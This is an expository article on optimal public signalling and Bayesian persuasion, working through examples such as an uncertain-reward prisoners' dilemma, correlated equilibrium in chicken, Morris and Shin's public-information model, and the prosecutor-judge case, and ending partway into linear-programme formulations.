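# Optimal public signalling to coordinating agents: recommendations, equilibria and linear programmes

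## The problem: a principal who can inform but not command

In public signalling, a problem in game theory, an informed principal tries to improve what a group of agents do by choosing what to announce to all of them. The principal knows, or can find out, a fact that bears on the agents' payoffs, while the agents know only how likely each possibility is. The principal can neither give them orders nor pay them, and so can influence them only through the announcement. Economists treat the problem as part of information design, also called Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) describes providing information as a way to influence behaviour, alongside changing people's incentives and making an action easier to carry out. In one of its examples, Google can reduce congestion by giving drivers noisy information about the state of the roads.

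People can do better when they are told less than the full truth, even if they are rational and know exactly how the principal decides what to announce. A small game shows how.

### A dilemma with an uncertain reward

In the ordinary prisoners' dilemma, each of two agents does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. *On the Hardness of Signaling* (Dughmi, 2018) adds an uncertain number θ to a cooperator's payoff. The table gives one agent's payoffs, and the game is symmetric.

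| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | θ − 1 | θ − 5 |
| Defect | 0 | −4 |

The agents know that θ lies between −3 and 3, with every value equally likely. They are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff.

If the other agent cooperates, an agent gains (θ − 1) − 0 by cooperating instead of defecting. If the other defects, the gain is (θ − 5) − (−4), which is also θ − 1. An agent who knew θ would therefore cooperate when θ is at least 1 and defect below that, whatever the other does. Cooperation also always raises the other agent's payoff by 4. This effect on another's payoff is an externality, and neither agent takes it into account. One agent's cooperation thus changes social welfare, the sum of the agents' payoffs, by (θ − 1) + 4 = θ + 3, which is positive whenever θ is above −3. A principal who wants high social welfare would like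 both agents to cooperate at practically every value of θ, but the agents themselves want to do so only in the top third of the range.

Dughmi's survey *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* (2017) compares three announcement policies for this game. If the principal reveals nothing, the agents act on the average value of θ, which is 0. Cooperating then lowers each agent's expected payoff by 1, so both defect and social welfare is −8. If the principal always reveals θ, the agents cooperate with probability 1/3. The average of θ in those cases is 2, which gives welfare of 2, so expected welfare overall is (1/3)(2) + (2/3)(−8) = −14/3, or about −4.7.

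Under the third policy the principal announces only whether θ exceeds −1, saying "High" if it does and "Low" if not. An agent who hears "High" knows that θ is between −1 and 3, with an average of (−1 + 3)/2 = 1, which is just enough for cooperation. Values between 1 and 3 exceed what the agents require by 1 on average, and values between −1 and 1 fall short by 1 on average. The two ranges are equally long, so the surplus offsets the deficit. Both agents cooperate when they hear "High", which happens with probability 2/3, and social welfare rises to −8/3, or about −2.7. Each agent's expected payoff is −4 with no information, −7/3 with full information and −4/3 with the partial announcement.

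When θ falls between −1 and 1, the agents cooperate, although each would have defected if they had learned the exact value. The principal has not deceived them, because they know the rule and draw the correct conclusion from the word they hear.

No other public rule does better, because the principal has a fixed surplus to use. Including a value of θ below 1 under High uses 1 − θ of that surplus and adds 2(θ + 3) to welfare. Values just below 1 add the most welfare per unit of surplus, so the principal should include those first and work downwards until the surplus runs out at θ = −1.

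At an average of exactly 1, the agents are indifferent, so defecting would be just as rational as cooperating. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, adopt the usual convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. The convention is harmless here, since a cut-off slightly above −1 makes cooperation strictly better and barely lowers the principal's payoff.

### The order of events, and why commitment matters

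In the general model, the state is the unknown fact that affects payoffs (θ in the dilemma). The principal and all the agents share a prior, which is the probability of each state before any announcement. A signalling scheme is a rule, fixed in advance, that gives the probability of each signal in each state. These probabilities may all be 0 or 1, as in the High and Low rule, or the scheme may be random, so that the same state can lead to different announcements.

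The principal first commits to a signalling scheme. Chance then draws the state from the prior, the scheme produces a signal, and the agents choose their actions and receive their payoffs. Signals get their meaning only from the scheme, so if the principal had committed to calling the upper range "Low", the agents would cooperate on hearing "Low".

Dughmi, following Kamenica and Gentzkow, defends the seemingly strong assumption that the principal can learn any state by noting that the state can be defined as the most detailed information the principal is able to get. The principal need not observe the state personally. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) give the example of a doctor who does not know a patient's condition but can choose a diagnostic test whose result depends on it.

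Commitment is the assumption that the principal follows the announced scheme whatever the state turns out to be. In what economists call cheap talk, by contrast, the informed party picks a message after learning the state. Suppose the principal in the dilemma did this. Cooperation raises welfare at every θ above −3, so the principal would always send whichever message made the agents cooperate. The agents would anticipate this and learn nothing from the message, so their estimate of θ would return to 0 and they would defect. A well-intentioned principal that cannot commit therefore gets −8, the same as if it had said nothing.

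Real principals may be unable to commit, and Dughmi's survey concedes that commitment may look like the most controversial assumption in the field. It replies that a principal who plays the same game many times has a reputation that can be worth more over a long horizon than any single lie. An organisation that runs an automated signalling service can also sign a contract or publish its source code, and agents can then check its record with statistical tests. Kamenica adds the example of school grades. The school may know every student's ability before it hands out a grade, but what matters is that employers know the grading policy and that the student population is large. These arguments support the assumption much better for routine, repeated announcements than for a single announcement in unusual circumstances, where agents have no record to check.

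### How a signal splits the prior

On hearing a signal, the agents revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Write μ(θ) for the prior probability of state θ and φ(θ, s) for the probability that the scheme produces signal s in that state. The probability of state θ after signal s is

μₛ(θ) = μ(θ) φ(θ, s) / P(s),

where P(s), the overall chance of the signal, is the sum of μ(θ) φ(θ, s) over all states. The resulting set of probabilities is the posterior.

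This is easier to follow in a version of the dilemma with three states, where θ is −2, 0 or 2, each with probability 1/3. These are the midpoints of the three thirds of the original range, and all the welfare figures above stay the same. The principal says High at 0 and 2, and Low at −2. The posterior on the states (−2, 0, 2) is (0, 1/2, 1/2) after High and (1, 0, 0) after Low. High occurs with probability 2/3 and Low with probability 1/3. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by these probabilities, is the prior, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

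The agents' posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, always average to the prior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of state θ after signal s, times the probability of s, equals μ(θ) φ(θ, s). Summing over signals gives μ(θ), because the φ terms sum to 1. A signal can therefore raise the agents' belief in a state only if another signal lowers it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a collection of posteriors that averages to the prior "Bayes plausible", and they prove that this is the only restriction on the posteriors a principal can produce. To make each posterior μₛ occur with probability τ(s) in such a collection, the principal sends signal s in state θ with probability μₛ(θ) τ(s) / μ(θ). Choosing a signalling scheme therefore amounts to choosing how to split the prior into posteriors.

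This also applies when the principal says nothing. Kamenica describes a model, due to the economist Lazear, in which police have too few patrols to cover a road. Suppose, for illustration, that the road is 100 miles long and the police have 20 patrols, each covering one mile. Speeding is worth 1 per mile to a driver, and the fine is 2.5, so drivers obey the limit wherever the chance of meeting a patrol is at least 0.4. If the police place patrols at random along the whole road, the chance is 0.2 everywhere and everyone speeds. If they patrol the same 20 miles every day, drivers obey on those 20. If they confine random patrols to a known stretch of 50 miles, the chance there is 0.4 and drivers obey on all 50. This splits drivers' belief about meeting a patrol from 0.2 everywhere into 0.4 on half the road and 0 on the other half. Here the police commit by sticking to a patrol pattern that drivers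 have learned.

### The game that agents play after a public signal

A public signal is one that every agent sees and knows the others see, so all agents hold the same posterior over the states. For each combination of actions, an agent's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs across the states, weighted by this posterior. After each signal, the agents therefore play an ordinary game with these expected payoffs. Dughmi uses this step to split a game with an uncertain state into one game per signal, each occurring with the probability of its signal.

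In the three-state dilemma, the agents put the average of θ into the payoff table. After High the average is 1, so each agent gets 0 under mutual cooperation, a lone cooperator gets −4, a lone defector gets 0, and each agent gets −4 under mutual defection. After Low the average is −2 and the corresponding payoffs are −3, −7, 0 and −4, so the game is again an ordinary prisoners' dilemma.

The literature uses Nash equilibrium to predict behaviour in such a game. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent has a chosen action, possibly a randomised one, and no agent gains by changing only their own choice. The equilibrium of the dilemma is easy to find because each agent's gain from cooperating does not depend on what the other agent does. Many games lack this property. Suppose two firms each earn 1 if both invest, and a firm that invests alone loses 1. It is an equilibrium for both to invest and also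 for neither to invest. This game has a complementarity because a firm's gain from investing grows when the other invests.

When the averaged table has several equilibria, the value of a signalling scheme depends on which one the agents play. Bergemann and Morris state explicitly that their main analysis lets the principal choose the equilibrium. Much of the literature shares this favoured-equilibrium assumption. The opposite approach, worst-case selection, judges a scheme by the equilibrium that is worst for the principal.

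### What a common announcement gives up

With private signals, the principal sends each agent a signal that the others do not see, which can achieve more than public signals. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely states, good and bad, and three agents who each adopt or reject an offer. The principal earns 1 if at least two of them adopt and 0 otherwise. The first agent adopts if the probability of the good state is at least 1/2, and the other two adopt if it is at least 2/3.

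With a public signal, two agents adopt only if the shared posterior is at least 2/3. If the principal produces such a posterior with probability q, the average posterior is at least 2q/3. This average must equal the prior of 1/2, so q is at most 3/4, and a public scheme achieves this bound.

With private signals the principal can reach 1. The first agent is told nothing and adopts on the prior alone. The principal recommends adoption to both of the others in the good state, but to only one of them, chosen by a fair coin, in the bad state. An agent who hears the recommendation gives the good state a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, which is just enough for that agent to adopt. At least two agents therefore adopt every time. Each agent's beliefs still average back to the prior, and the principal gains by ensuring that the two demanding agents never both adopt in the bad state.

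Despite this loss, public signals are worth studying in their own right. Dughmi argues that a shared channel is natural in many applications, and that equilibria are simpler to describe when all agents hold the same beliefs. With private signals, an agent must also reason about what the others have heard, and the game no longer reduces to a single table of averaged payoffs.

### Linear programmes and polynomial time

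Finding the best signalling scheme is an optimisation problem, and often one of a convenient kind. In a linear programme, one chooses a set of numbers so as to make a weighted sum of them as large (or as small) as possible, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same numbers. No chosen number is ever multiplied by another. The three-state dilemma fits this form. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities of announcing High when θ is −2, 0 and 2. The principal's problem is to

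maximise −8 + (2x₁ + 6x₂ + 10x₃)/3

subject to −3x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0, with each x between 0 and 1.

The first line is expected social welfare. The second requires the average of θ after High to be at least 1. This is a simple case of a persuasion constraint, an inequality ensuring that an agent gains nothing by departing from a recommendation. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the signal, so multiplying both sides by that probability keeps the constraint linear. The solution is x₃ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0, with a value of −8/3, as before.

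A linear programme is useful because computers can solve it quickly, meaning in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes, on any input, is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length. Exponential growth is much faster. For an input of length 100, the square is 10,000, while 2 to the power 100 is about 10³⁰, far more steps than any computer could carry out. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), recounts that linear programmes have had polynomial-time algorithms since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method. The guarantee for that method depends on the number of variables, the number of constraints and the number of bits needed to write the data down, so longer numbers may mean more arithmetic operations. Whether an algorithm could avoid the dependence on the number of bits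 was a famous open question until 24 November 2026, when OpenAI released a solution found by AI. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, lists this "strongly polynomial" algorithm among the major recent advances in the subject.

For public signalling, though, the size of the linear programme is usually the greater problem. Solving it takes time polynomial in its length, but that length can be enormous. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) writes the search for the best public scheme as a linear programme whose size is exponential in the number of agents, because there is one signal for every set of agents who might take the desired action. With thirty agents, there are more than a billion such sets.

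Sometimes a clever reformulation avoids the blow-up, and sometimes there is strong evidence that no reformulation can. That evidence usually comes from a large family of problems with no known fast method. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, where no known algorithm is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as difficult as these. Whether they have fast methods is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. A proof that a signalling problem is NP-hard therefore rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P and NP differ, as is widely assumed.

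## Public announcements and committed signals, 1974–2011

An early form of the persuasion constraint comes from games with no hidden state, where the principal has no facts to reveal and signals can only help the agents to coordinate. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, let agents base their choices on outside events that they observe before they play. Forges and Ray (2024), in a retrospective with the same title, write that Aumann was mainly interested in events whose probabilities people dispute, such as horse races and elections. Aumann's article is best known for the simpler case in which everyone agrees on the probabilities, which Rosenthal named "correlated equilibrium", also in 1974.

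### Correlated equilibrium and the game of chicken

In a correlated equilibrium, agents behave as if a mediator had picked a combination of actions at random and told each agent only their own action. The agents know the probabilities the mediator uses. No agent gains by departing from their suggested action while the others follow theirs.

Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) illustrates the idea with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one driver's payoffs.

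| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6 | 2 |
| Go straight | 7 | 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and gets 2 while the other goes straight and gets 7. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Swerving then yields 6(2/3) + 2(1/3) = 14/3 ≈ 4.67 on average, and going straight yields 7(2/3) = 14/3, so neither driver gains by switching.

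Suppose the drivers watch a public coin toss, and the first driver swerves on heads and the second on tails. Each driver is willing to comply because each knows the other will do the opposite. Each driver's average payoff is (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5, which is fair but slightly worse than in the mixed equilibrium.

Private suggestions give the drivers a higher average payoff. Aumann's mediator chooses with equal probability among three outcomes: both swerve, only the first driver swerves, or only the second does. A driver told to go straight knows that the other was told to swerve, and obeys because going straight yields 7 and swerving yields 6. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving then yields (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going straight yields 7/2 = 3.5, so this driver also obeys. Each driver gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average.

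The mediator can improve on this by more often suggesting that both swerve. Let a be the probability that both swerve, and let b and c be the probabilities that only the first or only the second swerves. When the first driver hears "swerve", obeying lowers that driver's payoff by 1 if the other swerves and raises it by 2 if the other goes straight, so the driver obeys if 2b ≥ a. Likewise, the second driver obeys if 2c ≥ a. Adding the two inequalities gives a ≤ b + c, so a is at most 1/2. The drivers' expected payoffs sum to 12a + 9(b + c), which is at most 9 + 3/2 = 10.5. The mediator reaches this limit with a = 1/2 and b = c = 1/4, which gives each driver 5.25.

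No public signal can do as well. After a public signal both drivers know the same things, and since there is no hidden state, the payoff table is unchanged. They must therefore play a Nash equilibrium of the original game after every signal, so a public scheme can produce only averages of Nash equilibria. In chicken the two payoffs sum to 9 or 9.33 in every Nash equilibrium, so a public scheme can average at most 9.33, compared with 10.5 for the private device. The private device works because a driver who hears "swerve" cannot be sure that the other will swerve too. If both heard the suggestion "both swerve", each would go straight.

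Public coins are still useful in games where the agents mainly need to match. In Aumann's version of the battle of the sexes, two agents get 2 and 1 if they both choose one option, 1 and 2 if they both choose the other, and nothing if they differ. Using a public coin to pick the option gives each of them 1.5 on average, compared with 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium. But some suggestions that would benefit both agents on average fail the equilibrium condition. Aumann also describes a prisoners' dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. Using a coin to pick the defector would give each agent 3 on average, but the agent asked to cooperate would refuse, because defecting would give them 1 instead of 0.

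A hidden state removes this limit on public signals, because an announcement such as "High" in the dilemma with an uncertain reward changes the payoff table. A public signal can thus help by changing beliefs about the state or by selecting among existing equilibria.

Aumann's 1987 article also gives correlated equilibrium a justification that needs no mediator. If the agents share a prior, and it is common knowledge that each of them maximises expected payoff given what they know, then the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. This result depends on the shared prior. Aumann shows that both players in a zero-sum game can expect to win 3 on average if they assign different probabilities to the same events. Most models of public signalling also assume a shared prior.

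### From messages to recommendations

Aumann's original example, from 1974, used a game with the four outcomes of chicken and a third action for each player. A device picked A, B or C with equal probability. The first player learned only whether it had picked A, and the second only whether it had picked C. In equilibrium, the first player went straight on learning that it was A, the second went straight on learning that it was C, and each swerved otherwise. Play would have been the same if the device had recommended "go straight" or "swerve" to each player instead of giving them this information.

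This substitution works however complicated the messages are. In any equilibrium where agents receive messages and respond to them, the mediator can work out what each agent would do on receiving each message and recommend that action instead. An agent may then know less, because several messages may have led to the same action. But the action was a best response to each of those messages, so it is still a best response when the agent knows only that one of them would have been sent, because the gain from obeying is an average of gains that were never negative. Any outcome that the mediator can achieve with messages is therefore also achievable with recommendations that the agents obey.

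The revelation principle generalises this result to include agents with private information, who first report what they know to the mediator. In his prize lecture, published online by the Nobel Prize (2018), Roger Myerson says that he and several other economists found the principle independently, building on ideas of Gibbard and Aumann. Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* requires agents to be willing to obey the mediator, which means that following the recommendation must be best for each agent who expects the others to obey. When the agents have no private information, this condition defines Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

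The argument carries over to public signals. If the agents respond to two different announcements with the same combination of actions, the principal can merge the two into one. Each agent's gain from complying is an average of the gains under the two original announcements. As long as the agents do not randomise, the principal therefore needs at most one announcement for each combination of actions, which makes the search for the best scheme finite.

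The argument relies on the assumption that the agents play the principal's favoured equilibrium. Recommending that two firms both invest does not rule out the equilibrium in which neither does. Kamenica notes that merely recommending actions may not be enough when the agents choose the equilibrium that is worst for the principal.

### When agents give a public signal too much weight

Aumann's devices and Myerson's mediator had no information about a state beyond what the agents already had. A public announcement about the economy, by contrast, informs people about the facts and gives them something to coordinate on. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) showed that these two roles can conflict.

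Their model has a very large population of agents. Each chooses a number aᵢ and would like it to be close to an unknown state θ and also close to the numbers that others choose. Agent i's payoff is

−(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄),

where Lᵢ is the average squared distance between i's number and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ over the population. The constant r, between 0 and 1, measures how much agents care about matching each other. Because the formula subtracts L̄, one agent's gain from guessing well what others will do is a loss for the rest. The matching terms cancel when added up, and welfare depends only on how close the actions are to θ. Morris and Shin define it as the average of −(aᵢ − θ)².

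Each agent's best choice is a weighted average of two estimates:

aᵢ = (1 − r) × (i's estimate of θ) + r × (i's estimate of the average action).

Every agent sees a public signal y, equal to θ plus random noise, and a private signal xᵢ, equal to θ plus its own noise. The public signal has precision α, defined as 1 divided by the variance of its noise, and the private signal has precision β, defined the same way. An agent who cared only about θ would weight the two signals in proportion to their precision, giving y a weight of α/(α + β).

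To find the equilibrium, suppose that everyone else puts weight κ on their private signal and 1 − κ on y. The average action is then κθ + (1 − κ)y, because private errors cancel out across a large population. Putting this into the best-choice formula, agent i's weight on xᵢ is (1 − r + rκ)β/(α + β). In equilibrium this must equal κ, so

κ = β(1 − r) / (α + β(1 − r)).

The private signal counts as if its precision were only (1 − r)β. Agents lean towards y because it helps them predict what others will do as well as θ. An agent whose private signal is more favourable than the public one expects others' estimates of θ to be closer to the public signal than their own is. The agent's estimate of what others think that others think is closer still.

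An agent's error is κ times the private noise plus 1 − κ times the public noise, which gives expected welfare of

−[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]².

A more precise private signal always raises this number. A more precise public signal lowers it whenever

α < (2r − 1)(1 − r)β,

which is possible only if r is greater than 1/2. The table shows the effect for r = 3/4 and β = 1. The loss is the average squared distance from θ.

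| Public precision α | Weight agents give the public signal | Weight in proportion to precision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 0.68 |

A public signal with an eighth of the precision of the private one increases the loss by a third compared with having no public signal. Agents are rational, but each ignores how their choice affects others' matching payoffs. Morris and Shin drew lessons for official statistics and central banks. One of their examples is Australia, which moved from monthly to quarterly reports of its trade balance because noise in the monthly figures was making financial markets too volatile.

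This harm arises only when agents have private information that the public signal can crowd out. If agents have only the public signal, each sets aᵢ = y, and welfare is −1/α, which always rises with the signal's precision. In the dilemma with an uncertain reward, by contrast, full disclosure is not the best policy even without private information, because the externality remains.

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics but disputed the conclusions people had drawn from it. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) is never more than 1/8, the value it takes at r = 3/4. A small increase in the public signal's precision therefore reduces welfare only if that signal has less than an eighth of the precision of an individual's private signal, whatever the value of r. Svensson considered this very unlikely for central banks, which spend far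 more on collecting and analysing data than any private agent, and cited evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. He also showed that welfare is higher with a public signal than without one as long as α is above (2r − 1)β. This threshold is always less than β, so a public signal as precise as the private ones is always better than none.

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in a reply to Svensson's *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted both conclusions. They pointed out that the threshold (2r − 1)β is close to β when agents care mostly about matching each other. They also questioned the assumption that errors in different signals are unrelated. In their new example, two agents' private signals share a common error, like a mistaken conventional wisdom. The central bank can observe one signal with that error and one without it. If it publishes the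 best estimate from both, its announcement is more precise but includes the error that agents already share.

The outcome depends on how strongly the shared error affects the central bank's signal. If the error has twice the weight there that it has in the agents' signals, their formula gives a loss of about 0.39 for publishing the best estimate, against 0.35 for publishing the clean signal alone. Svensson had already addressed this example in his comment. He argued that a bank that only collected and averaged private signals would have the shared error at the same weight as the agents. The loss from publishing the best estimate is then only 0.2. The original warning therefore depends on poor public data, or on a public source that is more exposed to shared errors than the people it informs.

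Later work changed other parts of the model and reached different answers. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, let the central bank act on the economy directly as well as making announcements, and found that this considerably strengthened Morris and Shin's conclusions. In *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, agents reason only a few steps about what others believe, as people do in experiments. With this change to the original model, public information always raises welfare. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, studied a broader class of economies and confirmed that complementarity makes actions more sensitive to public information.

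### The prosecutor and the judge

In Morris and Shin's model, the principal could choose only how precise a signal to send. Kamenica and Gentzkow let the principal choose any signalling scheme, starting with the case of a single agent.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses an investigation (which tests to order and which witnesses to call) and must report the full result.

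Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The best investigation for the prosecutor returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and, with probability 3/7, for an innocent one. The chance of a "guilty" result is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half of the defendants who receive it are guilty, so the judge is just willing to convict. She does so 60% of the time, although she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

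The prosecutor cannot obtain convictions more than 60% of the time, because each conviction needs a posterior probability of guilt of at least 0.5 and the posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3 (0.3/0.5 = 0.6). The judge gains nothing from the investigation, since she reaches the correct verdict 70% of the time, as she would by always acquitting.

### The concave envelope

Kamenica and Gentzkow turned this reasoning into a general method. Let v(μ) be the principal's expected payoff when the agent holds posterior μ and responds to it. For the prosecutor, v is 0 when the probability of guilt is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

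The principal's expected payoff from a signalling scheme is the average of v at the posteriors it produces, weighted by their probabilities. The best investigation produces the posteriors 0 and 0.5, where the graph of v has heights 0 and 1. The straight line joining these two points has height 0.6 at the prior of 0.3, and this height is the prosecutor's expected payoff. Any other scheme also gives a point directly above the prior that is an average of points on the graph. The principal can reach every such point, since the only restriction on posteriors is that they average to the prior.

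The highest such points, taken over all priors, form the concave envelope of v, the lowest concave function that lies on or above it. For the prosecutor, the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. The most the principal can achieve is the height of the envelope at the prior, and signalling helps exactly when the envelope is above v there. Kamenica and Gentzkow credit Aumann and Maschler with a very similar method for repeated games in which only one player knows which game they are playing.

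If v is concave, it is its own envelope and the principal should reveal nothing. If v is convex, the envelope joins its values at the extreme posteriors and the principal should reveal everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a lobbyist who can commission a study for a politician. The politician sets a policy equal to her estimate of the socially best one, ω. The lobbyist prefers the policy λω + (1 − λ)ω*, where ω* is a fixed extreme policy and λ is between 0 and 1. Apart from terms that no study can change on average, the lobbyist's payoff is (2λ − 1) times the square of the politician's estimate, which is convex if λ is above 1/2 and concave if it is below. The lobbyist therefore commissions either a fully revealing study or none. Because a biased study never does better here, Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that real biased studies may be aimed at people who are not fully rational,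 or come from lobbyists who cannot commit to leaving the results alone.

Two features of the prosecutor's scheme hold much more widely. When the agent takes the action that the principal likes least, she is certain that it is right. The judge, for example, never acquits a guilty defendant. When the agent remains uncertain, she is, except in special cases, indifferent between two actions. If she strictly preferred the one the principal wanted, the principal could adjust the signal to induce it more often.

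### What commitment adds

The prosecutor's 60% depends on his having to report what he finds. If he could announce any result he liked, the judge would learn nothing, as with cheap talk, and would always acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that the law comes close to enforcing this requirement. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and they will willingly disclose evidence against the accused. Major medical journals provide a similar safeguard by requiring researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients.

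Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a weaker form of commitment allows the same outcomes as the basic model. The prosecutor may see the result privately and withhold some or all of it, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify anything he does tell her. He would not want to extend the investigation after seeing the result, since the judge already convicts after "guilty" and there is nothing left to find out after "innocent". If the principal cannot commit at all, the model still gives an upper limit on the principal's gain, because no other form of communication can produce a larger one.

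### Several receivers

Kamenica and Gentzkow discuss groups of agents only briefly, but they identify two cases in which their method still applies. The principal can solve each agent's problem separately if the agents do not affect one another, the principal's payoff is a sum over agents, and each agent gets a separate message. If the principal can only make public announcements, they can work out what the group would do at each shared posterior and define v as the principal's resulting payoff. The envelope argument then applies unchanged, even if the agents' payoffs depend on each other's actions.

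In the dilemma with an uncertain reward, let m be the agents' expected value of θ after an announcement. Social welfare is −8 if m is below 1, because both agents defect, and 2(m − 1) if m is 1 or more. In the three-state version, m lies between −2 and 2. The envelope rises in a straight line from −8 at m = −2 to 0 at m = 1. At the prior average of 0 it equals −8/3, the same value the linear programme gave.

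Using the average instead of the full posterior does not always give the right value. When θ can be any number from −3 to 3, the line is at −8 when m = −3 and at −2 when m = 0, but the best scheme reaches only −8/3. To achieve −2, the principal would need to convince the agents a quarter of the time that θ was exactly −3, and the prior gives that single value no probability. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the graph of the average can be used to tell correctly whether signalling helps, but that its height is only an upper limit on what the principal can achieve. The exact answer requires the envelope over full posteriors, which is hard to draw or compute when there are many states.

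A principal who does not care about social welfare can make a whole group worse off through public signals. Alonso and Câmara's *Persuading Voters* (2016) describes three voters who decide by majority whether to adopt a policy, and a politician who wants it adopted. There are three equally likely states, and in each a different voter gains 1.1 from the policy while the other two lose 1 each. Under the prior, every voter expects to lose 0.3 and votes against the policy. If the politician revealed the state, the two losers would vote against it.

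The politician instead runs a public test that rules out one state, leaving two voters who could still gain from the policy. Each of them has an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, an average gain of 0.05, and so votes in favour. The policy always passes, and each voter loses 0.3 on average. The judge could not lose in this way because she could always ignore the evidence and acquit, but a single voter cannot overrule the majority.

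The envelope method fails when agents care about each other's actions and the principal can send them private signals, since each agent's choice then also depends on what the others may have heard. A bidder in an auction, for example, may bid differently on the same estimate of an item's value if she thinks her rivals are well informed. In Chicken, an extreme case, the private device raises each driver's payoff from 4.67 to 5.25 without changing anyone's beliefs about any state.

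Bergemann and Morris connect these strands by asking what the principal knows and how many agents there are. Aumann's and Myerson's mediators deal with several agents but know nothing the agents do not, while the prosecutor has information but only one agent to persuade. When an informed principal faces several agents, recommendations can depend on the state as well as on chance. The persuasion constraints that Bergemann and Morris wrote down for this case from 2013 onwards are again linear.

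## Recommendations as a linear programme, 2013–2019

The three-state dilemma needed only three unknown numbers, because its two agents face the same choice and one inequality keeps both cooperating. Other games need more, because agents may differ in their payoffs and have several actions each, and the principal may want different agents to do different things. As long as the agents do not randomise, finding the best public announcement is still a linear programme.

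### The public programme

An action profile a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists one action for each of the n agents. Agent i's payoff, uᵢ(a, θ), depends on the whole profile and on the state θ, which has prior probability μ(θ). The principal's payoff is w(a, θ), which may be social welfare.

The principal announces a complete profile, so every agent hears what all of them should do. The unknowns are the probabilities φ(θ, a) of announcing profile a in state θ. The programme is to

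maximise Σ_θ Σ_a μ(θ) φ(θ, a) w(a, θ)

subject to

- φ(θ, a) ≥ 0 for every state and profile;
- Σ_a φ(θ, a) = 1 for every state;
- Σ_θ μ(θ) φ(θ, a) [uᵢ(a, θ) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0 for every profile a, every agent i and every other action b that i could take.

The objective is the principal's expected payoff when the agents comply. The last condition is the persuasion constraint, where a₋ᵢ denotes the actions of everyone except i. The square bracket is what agent i gains in state θ by complying instead of switching to b when the others comply.

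An agent who hears profile a complies if the average of this gain, weighted by the posterior μ(θ) φ(θ, a) / P(a), is at least zero, where P(a) is the overall chance of the announcement. As in the three-state dilemma, multiplying through by P(a) makes the condition linear, because P(a) does not depend on the state or on whether the agent complies. Bergemann and Morris note that this step needs P(a) to be positive. If the principal never announces a, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is harmless because no agent has to follow that announcement.

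One signal per profile is enough, because the principal can merge any signals that lead to the same profile. Adding the persuasion constraints for two such signals, s and t, gives the constraints for the merged signal, φ(θ, s) + φ(θ, t).

Splitting a signal, by contrast, can destroy compliance. In the three-state dilemma, the agents cooperate when they hear High. If the principal replaced High with two signals that revealed whether θ was 0 or 2, the single constraint for High would become two. The constraint at 0 would fail, so the agents would defect there. Bergemann and Morris conclude more generally that a principal has no reason to tell agents more than they will use in choosing their actions.

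With two states, two agents and two actions each, the programme has eight unknowns and eight persuasion constraints, few enough to solve by hand.

### Solving the investment game

Bergemann and Morris illustrate information design with two firms that each decide whether to invest. The state is good or bad with equal probability. A firm that invests earns x in the good state and −1 in the bad one, plus ε if the other firm also invests. A positive ε makes the investments complementary. In one version, each firm also gains z whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. This gain is a pure externality, which raises a firm's payoff without affecting its choice.

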